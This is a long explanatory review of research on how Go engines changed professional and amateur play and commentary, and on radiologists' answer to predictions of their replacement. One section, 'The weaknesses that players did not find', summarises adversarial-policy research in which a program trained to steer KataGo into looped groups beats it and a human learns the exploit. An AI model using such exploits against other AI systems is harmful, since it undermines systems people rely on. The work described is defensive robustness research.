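A cheating case helped validate the measure. In 2020 a 13-year-old professional confessed to using an engine in an online tournament game. Over her first 50 moves in that game, her average gap was 1.02 points, compared with 2.35 in her 51 other professional games.

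AlphaGo's victory barely changed how well the Korean professionals played. The gap between their moves and an AI's narrowed markedly only after October 2017, when Leela Zero became public and developers built study tools around it. DeepMind had published little more than AlphaGo's moves, including 50 games it played against itself. The new tools showed several candidate moves, the likely continuation after each and the estimated chance of winning. A player who disagreed could try a different move and see how the engine countered it.

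Military service, which is compulsory for Korean men and lasts 18 to 24 months, provided a comparison group. Players on a base had little time for engines and no powerful computer to run them on. Those who were serving when the programs appeared, and so missed at least six months with them, showed no improvement. After the public release, players with access reduced their gap by 0.28 percentage points a move relative to those in service. Between AlphaGo's match and the release, the difference was 0.08 points and could have been due to chance. Players who had served in 2015, before strong engines existed, did not play significantly worse, so military life alone does not explain the result.

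Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn from an AI system when they can see its reasoning as well as its actions. The month-by-month trend supports this conclusion better than the military comparison does, because the estimates of 0.28 and 0.08 are too imprecise to show that the effect grew. "Reasoning" also overstates what the tools display, which is continuations and scores without explanations. Players could also use a public engine to analyze any position as often as they liked, and they may have improved simply because they got much more feedback.

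*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger engine, KataGo, to score more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. Each move's quality score was 100 minus the gap, in percentage points of estimated win probability, between that move and KataGo's preferred move. Quality changed little for 66 years, then rose substantially after 2016 and 2017.

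Shin and colleagues also measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the database. The sooner that move came, the more novel they considered the game. Novelty naturally falls as a database grows, because later players have more past games to repeat, but it rose sharply after the engines arrived.

Novel moves also became nearly as good as other moves. Before the engines, they scored about 0.61 points lower, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, ordinary moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel ones by about 1.11, which reduced the gap to about 0.09 points. Shin and colleagues suggest that the engines freed players from tradition and that the resulting exploration improved their play, but they acknowledge that they have not established each step of this explanation.

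### Fewer ways to open a game

The engines changed which openings professionals chose and made those choices more alike. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 15 million moves by 1,714 players in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. It focused on joseki, defined as the first eight alternating moves in a corner, and compared the years before and after February 2017, when the first strong engine became public.

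The old favourites quickly became obsolete. The most common joseki of the new era had almost never appeared before, and soon made up 18.7 percent of all those played. By the engine's estimates, the new sequences were better balanced between the two players, which is what a joseki is for. But professionals also drew on far fewer of them:

| Measure of concentration | Before public engines | Peak afterwards |
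|---|---|---|
| Share of the four most common joseki | 8–13% | 37% |
| Herfindahl–Hirschman index | about 0.005 | about 0.05 |

The index is the sum of the squared shares of all joseki. A value of 0.005 corresponds to 200 equally popular sequences, and 0.05 to 20.

Choi and colleagues had no comparison group of professionals without engines. But concentration had been low and stable for about 15 years, so a sudden change from some other cause is unlikely.

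Novelty and concentration can rise together because one study measures novelty in the sequence of moves across the whole board, while the other measures concentration in a single corner. If most professionals drop the same old joseki and adopt the same new ones, their games will depart from the historical record early but resemble one another more.

The strongest players converged most on the same joseki. By 2021 the ten most popular joseki made up 66.8 percent of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 percent of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think it takes great skill to understand an engine's moves because they come without explanations. Stronger players may also prepare more thoroughly.

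Lee has drawn a similar conclusion from watching results. Jo reports that Lee had expected the engines to raise everyone's level and end the reign of any single champion, but says that lower-ranked players now find it almost impossible to beat the top ones. *MIT Technology Review* reported the opposite, that engines had narrowed the gap by helping everyone perfect their openings, and that they had greatly improved training for women, long the underdogs of professional Go. Both accounts could be right if weaker players have caught up in the opening but still lose later in the game.

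### The dispute over move 60

Shin, Kim and Kim found the improvement in each player's first 50 moves or so. From move 51 to move 140, the curves from before and after the release of public engines overlap. In the larger study, Shin and colleagues scored only the first 60 moves of each game because people seemed to have learned from AI there. That study therefore did not measure whether players improved in the remaining three-quarters of a typical game.

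A competitive player and Go teacher argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that memorisation changes what the studies mean. Good players play much of the opening from memory, and the teacher makes no more than five to ten real decisions before move 60 in a typical tournament game. The decisions that settle a game usually come later. On this reading, professionals have memorised the engine's joseki but are otherwise no better at Go.

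Shin and colleagues had considered memorisation and tried to rule it out as the sole explanation:

- They removed the roughly 40 percent of human moves that matched the engine's first choice, and the rest had still improved.
- They looked at moves after the twentieth, by which point 99 percent of games have left every earlier sequence in the database, and found improvement there too, up to move 50.
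- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the engine's choice, and those had also improved.

In the first test, 40 percent of moves matched the engine's. The essayist Henrik Karlsson took this to mean that memorisation could explain 40 percent of the improvement, but the paper's main text does not break down the improvement in this way.

All three tests assume that a player in a new position has nothing to remember. The teacher replies that this assumption suits chess, where the whole board matters to the next move, but not the early stages of Go, where players memorise corners. In one practice game, move 7 produced a position that was not in a database of 80,000 games. Yet by move 36, both players had made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board.

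The first test has a similar weakness. Early in the game, more than ten moves may be almost equally good, and experts know many of them, so a player who plays the engine's second choice from memory is counted as departing from the engine. In the third test, an opponent who picks the second choice is also counted as departing from the engine, even though the player may well have studied the reply.

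These objections seriously weaken the tests, and the findings on joseki are consistent with the objections. Choi and colleagues also report that professionals now spend less time on joseki and more on the later stages, which they cannot prepare. But the teacher goes too far in concluding that play after move 60 has not improved. In the post, the teacher reinterprets published results without scoring any games independently, and the Korean data behind the claim end in March 2020, less than two and a half years after Leela Zero came out. Professionals may need longer than that to learn general lessons for the middle game.

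The measure could also miss real improvement. As the teacher points out, how much an error lowers a player's winning chances depends on how close the game is. On an empty board, changing komi by a single point moved the teacher's engine's estimate of White's winning chances from 60 percent to 44 percent. A player who is already far behind has little chance of winning left to lose. If better openings now bring professionals to move 60 in closer games, the same mistake would lower their winning chances more than it used to, and the measure could show no improvement even if they were playing better.

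If professionals improved only in the opening, that would not necessarily mean they had learned by rote. A commenter on the teacher's later essay, *how go players disempower themselves to ai*, suggested that engines may have produced the ideas most accessible to people in the first 60 moves. The evidence that professionals' openings improved is strong, but nobody has yet shown whether their later play did. A good test would score later moves in points instead of winning chances, and compare games from before 2016 with games from the 2020s.

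### More complicated positions

Another study, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026), follows professional games well past move 60. It measures how far different parts of the board depend on one another, which describes the kind of positions players create but not how well they handle them.

KataGo can predict who will own each point at the end of the game. Cerioli and colleagues add a stone at a random empty point, record how the prediction changes for every group of stones and every contested area, and repeat this with other random stones. Two groups or areas are linked if their predictions tend to change together, and the link is stronger when they are close to each other. The position's "tension" is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these links, a number that rises as the links become stronger and more numerous. A player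 can treat each fight separately when tension is low, but one move may affect several fights at once when it is high.

Tension in professional games, summed over the first 200 moves, was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007. It began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has since stayed above its old level. AlphaGo cannot have started the rise, which began before it appeared. Cerioli and colleagues note that the rise began in the era of earlier programs such as Crazy Stone, but those programs were much weaker than professionals, and the timing alone does not show that players learned from them.

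Higher tension does not necessarily mean better play. Random moves produce a great deal of tension, and among amateurs it falls as players get stronger, because beginners start crowded fights that they cannot resolve. The rise in tension among professionals is interesting because their games have also come to resemble the engines' in how many stones the players capture and how far apart successive moves are.

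Cerioli and colleagues counted a move as an error if it lost at least three points, and looked only at positions where either side still had a realistic chance of winning. Professionals since 2016 made almost no errors in the first 40 moves, but they erred on about 5 to 10 percent of moves between moves 80 and 150, and on almost 15 percent near move 180. Tournament engines erred on about 2 percent of moves on average.

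Fatigue and time pressure may explain some of the late errors, and using KataGo to evaluate moves may favour engines built like it. The pattern still fits the teacher's description of players who are excellent while their preparation lasts. It does not confirm the claim that they have stopped improving, because the study includes no error rates for professionals before 2016. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that people have learned to play in more complex positions but still handle them less well than engines do.

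### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a handicap match in Seoul. He placed two black stones before White's first move, and White received only half a point of komi. He lost the first game. The Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo* covered the second, on 19 July, which he won by 4½ points after about 290 moves and nearly five hours. Cheon (2026), in *Shin Jin-seo, "Humanity's Representative", Overcomes AI with Two Stones*, calls him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game. On 21 July he won the deciding game by 11½ points.

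Shin Jin-seo's two-stone handicap was large. Guancha's *World's Top-Ranked Korean Player Beats AI with Two Stones* (2026), relaying the Korean news agency Yonhap, puts his lead at the start of the final game at 18½ points and his chance of winning at 99 percent. That estimate assumes opponents of equal strength. Professionals who take two stones against FineArt, another top engine, lose about 90 percent of their casual online games, according to Nate Morse, an American Go teacher interviewed by the game designer Frank Lantz. If Shin had a 10 percent chance in each game, his chance of winning at least two out of three would have been about 3 percent.

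The conditions probably helped him. Online, professionals have about a minute for each move. Here Shin Jin-seo had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. *Yangcheng Evening News*'s *Korean 9-dan Shin Jin-seo Defeats KataGo* (2026) adds that the engine had to stop calculating while he was thinking. Morse says the organisers had also turned down the features that make KataGo more aggressive when it gives a handicap. Those features normally favour moves that a weaker opponent would find hard to answer.

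Shin Jin-seo's second game against KataGo bears on the dispute over memorisation, because moves he had memorised from the engine gave him a real advantage against it. He chose the flying knife, a long and notoriously difficult joseki, because it fills much of a corner and so left the engine less room to catch up. Morse explains that KataGo predicted a complicated fight in which a human would go wrong, but Shin Jin-seo had already learned the answers from KataGo.

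They did not win the game for him, though. KataGo attacked in the middle game, and Shin Jin-seo said afterwards that at one point he thought he was losing. He calmed down, found the right move and made no serious mistake in the endgame. Morse considers surviving such a fight unprecedented, although he thinks the handicap settings might have let KataGo win it. In the first game Shin Jin-seo had played too cautiously, then too aggressively, and lost after starting a fight in the centre.

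He won the final game by avoiding fights. He gave up only 7 of his 18½ points, partly on purpose, by choosing slightly inferior moves that made the position simpler. Morse notes that fair compensation for moving second is also about 7 points, but doesn't believe the player could have drawn with KataGo as Black in a game without komi. A player who starts level has no lead from which to give up points to simplify the game, and has to take on the complicated positions where engines do best.

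The match therefore shows that Shin Jin-seo, the best human player, can keep a two-stone lead against this version of KataGo under slow time limits and with some of its features switched off. It does not show that he could win without a handicap, or how a champion from before 2016 would have done with the same two stones, so it cannot settle how much of his strength comes from training with engines. He still judges their moves for himself. In commentaries on his own championship games, according to Lantz's interview with Morse, he has sometimes said that he believed a move KataGo recommended was an error.

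The sponsors hope to hold a match every year. Morse expects that next time KataGo may be allowed to calculate during its opponent's turns and use its handicap settings, again giving two stones. If Shin Jin-seo won under those conditions, the engine's settings would no longer be a likely explanation for his win.

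## How Go commentators and amateurs came to rely on the machine

Go fans mostly get an engine's evaluation from commentators or by running the engine at home. Korean broadcasters put the engine's estimate on screen, much as chess broadcasters did with the evaluation bar. The channels keep old programmes on YouTube, so researchers can track how the commentators' language changed.

Kwak (2026), in *When AI Becomes Routine*, analyzed 609 videos, about 1,900 hours of footage from 2016 to 2025. The videos come from two cable broadcasters, BadukTV and K-Baduk, and five channels run by individuals (four professional players and a Go journalist). Kwak divided the decade into four phases: the two months before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the shock that followed, the spread of public engines from 2018, and routine use from 2021. Only BadukTV covers all four phases, so the data on long-term trends come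 from that channel, mainly from its most watched matches.

### From naming the AI to quoting its numbers

Software transcribed the speech, and Kwak searched the transcripts for two kinds of words. Some name the source, such as "AI" or "KataGo". Others refer to what it displays: the graph, a player's chance of winning, the "blue spot" that marks the recommended move, or a lead given to a decimal place. Real Go scores come in whole or half points, so a commentator who mentions a lead of 1.6 points is almost certainly reading the number from an engine. Kwak excluded percentages that described a player's past results.

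In a check of 150 sentences that these rules flagged, 145 were about AI output. In a separate sample of 255 sentences, the rules caught three clear references to AI but missed three others, including a pun that fuses Shin Jin-seo's name with the Korean word for AI. Six cases are too few for a firm estimate, but the true share of such sentences could easily be double the measured one. Kwak treats the count as a lower bound.

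On BadukTV since 2021, 2.63 percent of sentences refer to AI output, or about one in 38. Kwak also examined 54 broadcasts from this period, most of them from the cable channels, and found the win-probability graph on screen about 98 percent of the time. The contrast is striking, but the two figures measure different things. A graph can stay on screen for hours while the commentators introduce the players and explain the fights, and nobody would expect them to discuss it in most sentences. The 2.63 percent is also the highest share of any phase:

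| BadukTV | Refer to AI output (share of all sentences) | Of these, name the AI only | Quote its display only | Do both | Name the AI (share of all sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016–2017 | 0.38% | 76.4% | 23.6% | 0% | 0.29% |
| 2018–2020 | 1.35% | 40.9% | 55.5% | 3.6% | 0.60% |
| 2021–2025 | 2.63% | 50.1% | 46.3% | 3.5% | 1.41% |

At first, commentators talked about AI as a topic. During AlphaGo's first game against Lee, one remarked that AI might take longer than expected to catch up with humans. Another said that AI "clearly has weaknesses" but that nobody had been able to find them. In the last phase, a commentator might say "It says to block on this side now", using a Korean verb ending that attributes the statement to someone else without identifying the source. When the graph jumped, the commentator might exclaim, "Oh, it widens a lot here."

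BadukTV's commentators now name the AI nearly five times as often as they did in 2016 and 2017, as shown in the last column, which is calculated from Kwak's other figures. They quote its display about fifteen times as often, so naming makes up a smaller share of a much larger total. Kwak's conclusion that the label "AI" has receded while talk of its numbers has persisted is therefore true only of their shares. The early percentages also come from only 72 sentences, most of them spoken before any strong engine was public, when commentators had few numbers to quote.

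After 2020, BadukTV's commentators partly returned to naming the AI. Kwak found that they did so mostly when quoting it as a source or crediting it with a particular move. K-Baduk's commentators name the AI much less. Kwak's combined total for the two broadcasters since 2021 implies that K-Baduk's share of name-only sentences is about 21 percent, compared with 50 percent for BadukTV.

Broadcasters and individual creators both refer to AI output in about 2.4 percent of sentences, but the broadcasters name the AI without quoting its display in 35.9 percent of those cases, compared with 25.2 percent for the creators. K-Baduk's share is lower than that of any of the five creators, so the difference between the groups comes entirely from BadukTV. The difference was no longer significant when Kwak's statistical test accounted for similarities between sentences from the same channel.

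A narrower difference did hold up in that test. When they don't name the AI, broadcasters tend to talk about the graph, while creators tend to read out the chance of winning. This may be due to what each channel shows on screen, which Kwak did not compare.

### Whether viewers can question a source nobody names

Kwak argues that a commentator's wording affects whether viewers can challenge the machine. "KataGo prefers this move" lets them ask whether KataGo is reliable in such positions, while "Black is at 83 percent" sounds like a fact about the game. Kwak calls the first kind of phrase a hook of contestability. Another kind of phrase contrasts the machine with people, as when a commentator says that a move raises the winning chances to 55 percent but that a human could not really play that way.

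The only evidence about audiences comes from live chat. Kwak took 48 moments when a commentator referred to AI output, matched each with a stretch of the same video without such a reference, and coded 619 messages by hand. Viewers brought up AI in 20.4 percent of messages around the commentators' references, compared with 5.8 percent around the matched stretches. Most viewers who expressed a position on the AI's judgment deferred to it ("The AI's judgment is the proof"), though one wrote, "So KataGo's reading really is weak."

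Kwak presents the chat analysis as exploratory, and it doesn't test the claim about naming. It compares moments with and without AI talk, but testing the claim requires comparing named with unnamed sources. Commentators and viewers may also have been reacting to the same swing in the game. When a commentator only quoted the AI's numbers, viewers sometimes named the AI themselves, so they evidently knew the source, which counts against the claim.

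The wording may also have changed simply because commentators don't read out what is already on screen. Kwak replies that they do read out the percentages and point leads, and leave out only the label. But the label is the most redundant part, so they would drop it first, just as a football commentator gives the score without adding that it comes from the scoreboard.

Kwak's second reply is that the arrival of the graphics cannot explain a later shift towards numbers, because they were already on screen about 87 percent of the time in six BadukTV videos from the third phase. But BadukTV's shift came earlier, between the second and third phases, when public engines and their graphics spread, and the channel later moved back towards naming the engine. The graphics therefore remain a good explanation for the main trend, and Kwak accepts that transcripts alone cannot rule them out. An experiment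 could show viewers the same clip, containing a wrong evaluation, with and without the engine's name to test whether the name makes them more likely to object.

The worry is more serious when viewers cannot tell whose judgment they are hearing. Creators often display the engine's recommended moves on the board, and may point at one and say only "This side looks good." A viewer who disagrees does not know whether the opinion is the professional's or KataGo's. In Go this does little harm, because viewers assume an engine is involved and the engine is nearly always right. Kwak is more concerned about people speaking this way in fields where AI is less reliable.

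### Engines in games without prizes

An amateur playing online can also present an engine's judgment as their own, and the opponent has no engine display that would reveal this. Vazquez Nunez (2026), the teacher who doubts that professionals have improved beyond the opening, described the problem in *how go players disempower themselves to ai*, a May essay on the forum LessWrong. From 2020 the teacher reviewed games for an online Go school. Its league had no ratings or prizes, so the staff expected little cheating, but some students began playing better than their teachers could. In a few games, both sides played the engine's top moves from start to finish.

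The teacher now estimates that about half the students used an engine in at least one game, and that one in ten did so habitually. The staff were reluctant to accuse anyone, so they hinted by telling students that certain games were "too good to review". Some students confessed in private. Over the years the teacher interviewed many of them about why they had done it.

Most described curiosity and laziness. They had meant to play normally, but got stuck on an annoying move and glanced at a second monitor where the engine was already running. Others wanted to look competent in front of the school. Some of these chose their own moves but used the engine to reject any that lost more than a set number of points.

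The teacher was shocked that every student claimed to have stayed in control. The students felt that they were still thinking, improving and expressing their own style, and that the engine helped them realise a potential they already had. The teacher thinks they were mistaken, and compares them to mathematics students who can follow each line of a proof but are lost when they face a new problem in an exam. Players who can always look up the answer are never tested in this way.

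The same illusion may make cheating harder to detect. People who suspect cheating in a game usually check it with their own engine. According to the teacher, the engine's moves then seem natural to them, so they underestimate how often players cheat. If so, this is a problem for anyone who checks a decision after seeing the machine's answer.

All this is one teacher's account of one school. The figures are estimates, based partly on the teachers' sense of which games looked too strong, and the essay says that it offers impressions from anecdotes and no rigorous case. The teacher also reports that cameras stopped almost all engine use in important online tournaments, though a determined cheat could easily have got round them. The essay attributes this to engine use being a passive habit that a small obstacle can break. Fear of being seen would explain it just as well, and players may behave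 better at important events anyway.

Readers raised several good objections in the comments:

- Cheating in a friendly game is wrong mainly because it deceives an opponent who wanted to play a person. On this view the loss of the cheat's own agency is a side issue.
- Online players received secret help before strong engines existed, for instance from a stronger friend, so engines may have made an old habit easier without creating it.
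- Amateurs have always borrowed their judgment from professionals and joseki references, often without understanding what they copied.

Vazquez Nunez answered the last objection by saying that people used to delegate mostly to other people but now hand cultural and economic power to systems that are unlikely to share human interests. That argument concerns society at large and doesn't explain why copying KataGo should be worse for a Go player than copying a master. A better reason, found in the students' accounts, is that a joseki book covers a few standard corners, while an engine supplies an answer for every move, at the moment the player would otherwise have had to think.

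### The weaknesses that players did not find

The commentator who said in 2016 that AI had undiscovered weaknesses was right. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that researchers trained solely to beat top engines. It did not play Go especially well, but it steered the game towards a group of stones that loops back on itself, which the engine misjudged until it was too late to avoid disaster. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives the program's win rate against a 2022 version of KataGo as 97 percent. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, then learned the method and beat several superhuman engines without a computer's help.

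Professionals had been training with engines for years before another program exposed the flaw. They were unlikely to come across it, since someone trying to win an ordinary game seldom builds a loop. David Wu, KataGo's creator, explained in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later research, that loops are also rare when the engine plays itself, so it has too few examples to learn from.

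The later research found a different kind of blind spot, involving a rule against repeating an earlier position. The rule almost never affects the best move. When Wu varied the rule in the positions where it did matter, the network's predictions stayed the same, so the network had apparently learned to ignore it.

Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs. KataGo's developer had already made the first, by adding examples of the problem to the engine's training. The researchers made the other two, by putting KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence and by building an engine on a different type of neural network. The first two repairs protected KataGo well against the attacks it had trained on, but newly trained attack programs beat all three engines. One won more than half its games against a May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move. Finding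 attacks that worked against deep search did take more computing power than before.

Ordinary users are now much less likely to see the flaw. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo correctly judges the vast majority of looped positions that it used to get wrong, because its training now includes many examples added by hand. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because loops vary in size and in how they interact with nearby groups, and there are too many combinations to cover.

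A community that treats the engine as an oracle is therefore right nearly all the time, but would struggle to notice when the engine is wrong. A commentator who starts from the engine's number and looks for reasons to support it will probably find reasons for a wrong number too. Consulting a second engine would not have helped because, according to Wu, almost every engine people could test had the same weakness.

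People could have caught this error, though. Wu points out that humans can usually understand a looped group after a few examples, while the network needs a great many and still fails on some. After the researchers published the flaw, online players found more versions of it, and KataGo's developers added those to its training. Nate Morse, the American teacher, told Lantz in *Go Lives* that an online group of computer Go enthusiasts still collects positions that KataGo misreads, and that its members are delighted when someone brings them a new one. These positions are usually very complicated fights over whether a group of stones can survive.

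## How radiologists answered the prediction of their replacement

When Geoffrey Hinton predicted that machines would replace radiologists, no machine had yet beaten them at their work as a whole. Radiologists therefore had to answer a forecast, whereas chess and Go players had to explain actual defeats.

### What Hinton forecast and what he advised

At a 2016 Toronto conference on the business of machine learning, Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. Gans, who was there, remembers that nobody on the stage objected.

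Gans separates the forecast from the advice. Hinton had the expertise to predict how well a network would read images, but hospitals' need for radiologists also depended on what else they do, how many scans other doctors order, and what insurers and regulators allow. The advice had some logic, because an American radiology residency often lasts five or six years. If the forecast had been right, doctors starting in 2016 would have qualified just as the machine overtook them. But the advice assumed that a better machine would remove the need for the doctor.

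Hinton continued to argue for AI in medicine. In reply to critics who object that neural networks cannot explain their diagnoses, he wrote a "2" on a piece of paper and pointed out that people cannot fully explain how they recognise one either (University of Toronto, *A recipe to save lives*). In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction (Lohr, 2025, *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*).

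By June 2026 he was calling it "a bad prediction". He gives two main reasons in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). Cheaper reading leads doctors to order more scans, so efficiency did not reduce the need for radiologists. He had also based his picture of the job on a former student who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans. Both reasons count against the advice more than the forecast. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans "in the end", with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones. But he no longer gives a date, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong.

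### What the profession replied

Radiologists most often reply that reading images is only part of their job. John Mongan, a radiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, says in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* that the forecasters "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology". Radiologists also decide how to scan a patient, advise other doctors and perform image-guided procedures.

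It is less clear how much of radiologists' time goes to reading images. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist and former president of the Radiological Society of North America, averaged two observational studies, one of 14 radiologists in Canada and one of a single trainee specialist. His paper, *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (2025), reports that performing and interpreting imaging studies took 66.7 percent of their time. Gans, relying on Deena Mousa's account, estimates that diagnosis takes about a third. Langlotz's category includes carrying out procedures, which may explain some of the gap, and his samples are small.

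The reply describes the work correctly, but it is easy to overstate. In Langlotz's figures, talking to patients took 0.2 percent of the time, or about one minute in an eight-hour day. Tonie Reincke, a Texas radiologist, told *Fortune* that a computer can't hold a crying patient's hand. She is an interventional radiologist, who treats patients directly, so the remark fits her own work. It would be a redefinition of the job if it were applied to most radiologists.

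Langlotz is also the source of the profession's favourite slogan: "Radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't." It closes *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?* (Langlotz, 2019), an editorial in one of the society's journals. His argument rests mainly on what he calls the long tail. One catalogue of radiology lists nearly 20,000 terms for disorders and findings, while researchers usually tested an algorithm on one disease or a handful. He also recalls that American radiologists rushed to buy software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, partly because they were paid extra for using it, but later evidence showed no appreciable effect on their accuracy.

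Langlotz accepted that programs could match specialists on common conditions, and he described what they still lacked. He also disclosed stock options in several AI companies, so he had an interest in radiologists adopting the technology as well as in the profession's survival.

The slogan that radiologists who use AI will replace those who don't is also a prediction, and it has not yet been tested. About 30 percent of American radiologists used AI routinely in 2025, according to the news site Issue Number One, but employers who are short of radiologists cannot replace the rest.

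Some radiologists think their colleagues are fooling themselves. Joshua Ewell, who directs a remote-reading practice, writes that "we interpreters of medical imaging will be replaced" in *The John Henry Generation*, named after the folk hero who beat a steam drill and died of the effort. He attributes his colleagues' optimism to ego and a feeling that replacement won't happen in their lifetime. He expects AI to relieve the shortage of radiologists at first. But because more scans can then be read, he expects the payment for each to fall, older radiologists to retire and good students to choose other fields. He thinks those who remain will handle complex cases, consultations and procedures.

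Ewell also says that the optimists know little about AI. But *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (2026) cites a survey of 1,041 radiologists and trainees in 54 countries, in which those with limited knowledge of AI were more likely to fear replacement. The survey doesn't show that the optimists are right, however, because people who like a technology are more likely to study it.

### How well machines read images in 2026

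The argument resumed in February 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic said on a podcast that AI had become better than radiologists at reading scans, and that "the most highly technical part of the job has gone away". Radiology Business' *Radiologists criticize Anthropic CEO’s recent comments about the specialty* collects the angry replies. Ben White, a neuroradiologist in Dallas, answered that this part of the job "hasn't meaningfully changed". He is right about the daily work, since radiologists still read the scans. Others said that AI executives exaggerate to attract investors. That may be true, but it doesn't affect how accurate the programs are, which depends on the task.

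AI programs are good at identifying screening mammograms that are almost certainly normal. Langlotz's 2025 review cites studies in which up to half of mammograms could go without human review, with accuracy as good as or better than an all-human system's, as long as people read the rest. Identifying clearly normal mammograms is a narrower skill than finding every cancer, and the large Swedish screening trial tested radiologists working with AI, not AI alone.

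Studies suggest that up to 40 percent of outpatient chest X-rays could skip human review. General-purpose models do less well. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three radiologists each answered 80 questions and scored between 58.8 and 81.3 percent, while their majority answer scored 76.3 percent. Gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open model, scored 69.0 percent on the 71 questions counted for it, above the lowest-scoring radiologist. As the title suggests, models can sometimes answer without using the X-ray, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model read it.

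The editorial *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* reports that programs built to find lung nodules, small spots that may be early cancers, have matched radiologists on low-dose CT scans. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) found that open general-purpose models failed at the same task. Two of them scored 0.43 to 0.44 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of scans. One of the two scored 0.958 for fluid around the lungs, though only nine scans had it.

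Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly a million brain-imaging studies, can interpret a complete examination and compare it with earlier ones. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) reports that it outperformed both general-purpose and specialised medical models. The model is not limited to a few diseases, which weakens the long-tail argument, but its results against other models do not show that it is better than radiologists.

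A laboratory at Ashoka University in India built a test of difficult diagnoses. Its paper, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (September 2025), reported scores of 83 percent for radiologists, 45 percent for trainees and 30 percent for the best model, GPT-5. Within three months, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 57 percent, according to the laboratory's update, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

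The second version has 200 cases and asks how confident the test-taker is in each answer. A confident correct answer earns full points, an equally confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. But The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that Gemini 3 Pro was almost as accurate as the radiologists. Much of the radiologists' lead therefore came from knowing when they might be wrong. Companies have since released newer models, and scores on this test rise within months.

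Machines surpass radiologists at some measurements. Theodora Potretzke of the Mayo Clinic used to estimate kidney volume with a ruler on the screen and some guesswork. Lohr reports that a program she helped design now does it instantly and more consistently, saving her 15 to 30 minutes each time. She is comfortable letting the program take the measurement, but she does the interpretation herself. A research program at the same clinic looks for changes in the pancreas that people cannot see. It may detect cancer up to two years earlier than usual, though hospitals are still testing it.

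Hinton's five-year forecast was wrong. The ten years he gave as an outer limit are now up, and machines match or surpass radiologists on a growing list of tasks. None of these studies shows a machine outperforming radiologists across the full range of images they read. But the gap on hard cases is now small enough that a radiologist who cites the 2025 scores is offering outdated reassurance.

### Permission to read without a doctor

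On 2 September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a European safety certification for software that reports some screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as the first such clearance for breast screening. The software reports on its own only the examinations it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. It may not be used for women who already have symptoms.

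European screening programmes have every mammogram read twice, and Vara estimates that about 97 percent of the images turn out normal. That makes it attractive to have software clear the normal ones, but accuracy is a poor guide to safety, since a program that cleared every image would be right about 97 percent of the time and miss every cancer. Safety depends on how many cancers are among the cleared cases. Constantin points out that Vara's main study tested a different way of using the software from the newly certified one, so it does not show how many cancers the certified use would clear.

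American regulators have moved more cautiously. In September 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared DeepHealth's chest X-ray program, which marks suspected abnormalities for a doctor to inspect (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) describes software that another company, Aidoc, is developing to write preliminary reports on more than 100 chest findings. The FDA has given it breakthrough status, which speeds up review but is not approval.

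### Why the jobs did not disappear

The advice to stop training radiologists turned out worse than the forecast. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, and Gans give these figures for the United States:

- The number of active radiologists has grown by about 10 percent in ten years.
- Average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. Gans quotes an average of $520,000, 48 percent above 2015 before inflation, and the difference may only reflect which year each survey covered.
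- In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job postings, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days.
- Training programmes offered a record 1,208 positions in 2025, 4 percent more than in 2024.

The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models across its departments. When Lohr visited in 2025, its radiology staff had grown by 55 percent since the forecast, to over 400. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, cites a shortfall of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area, but technologists operate the scanners, so that shortfall is not evidence about radiologists.

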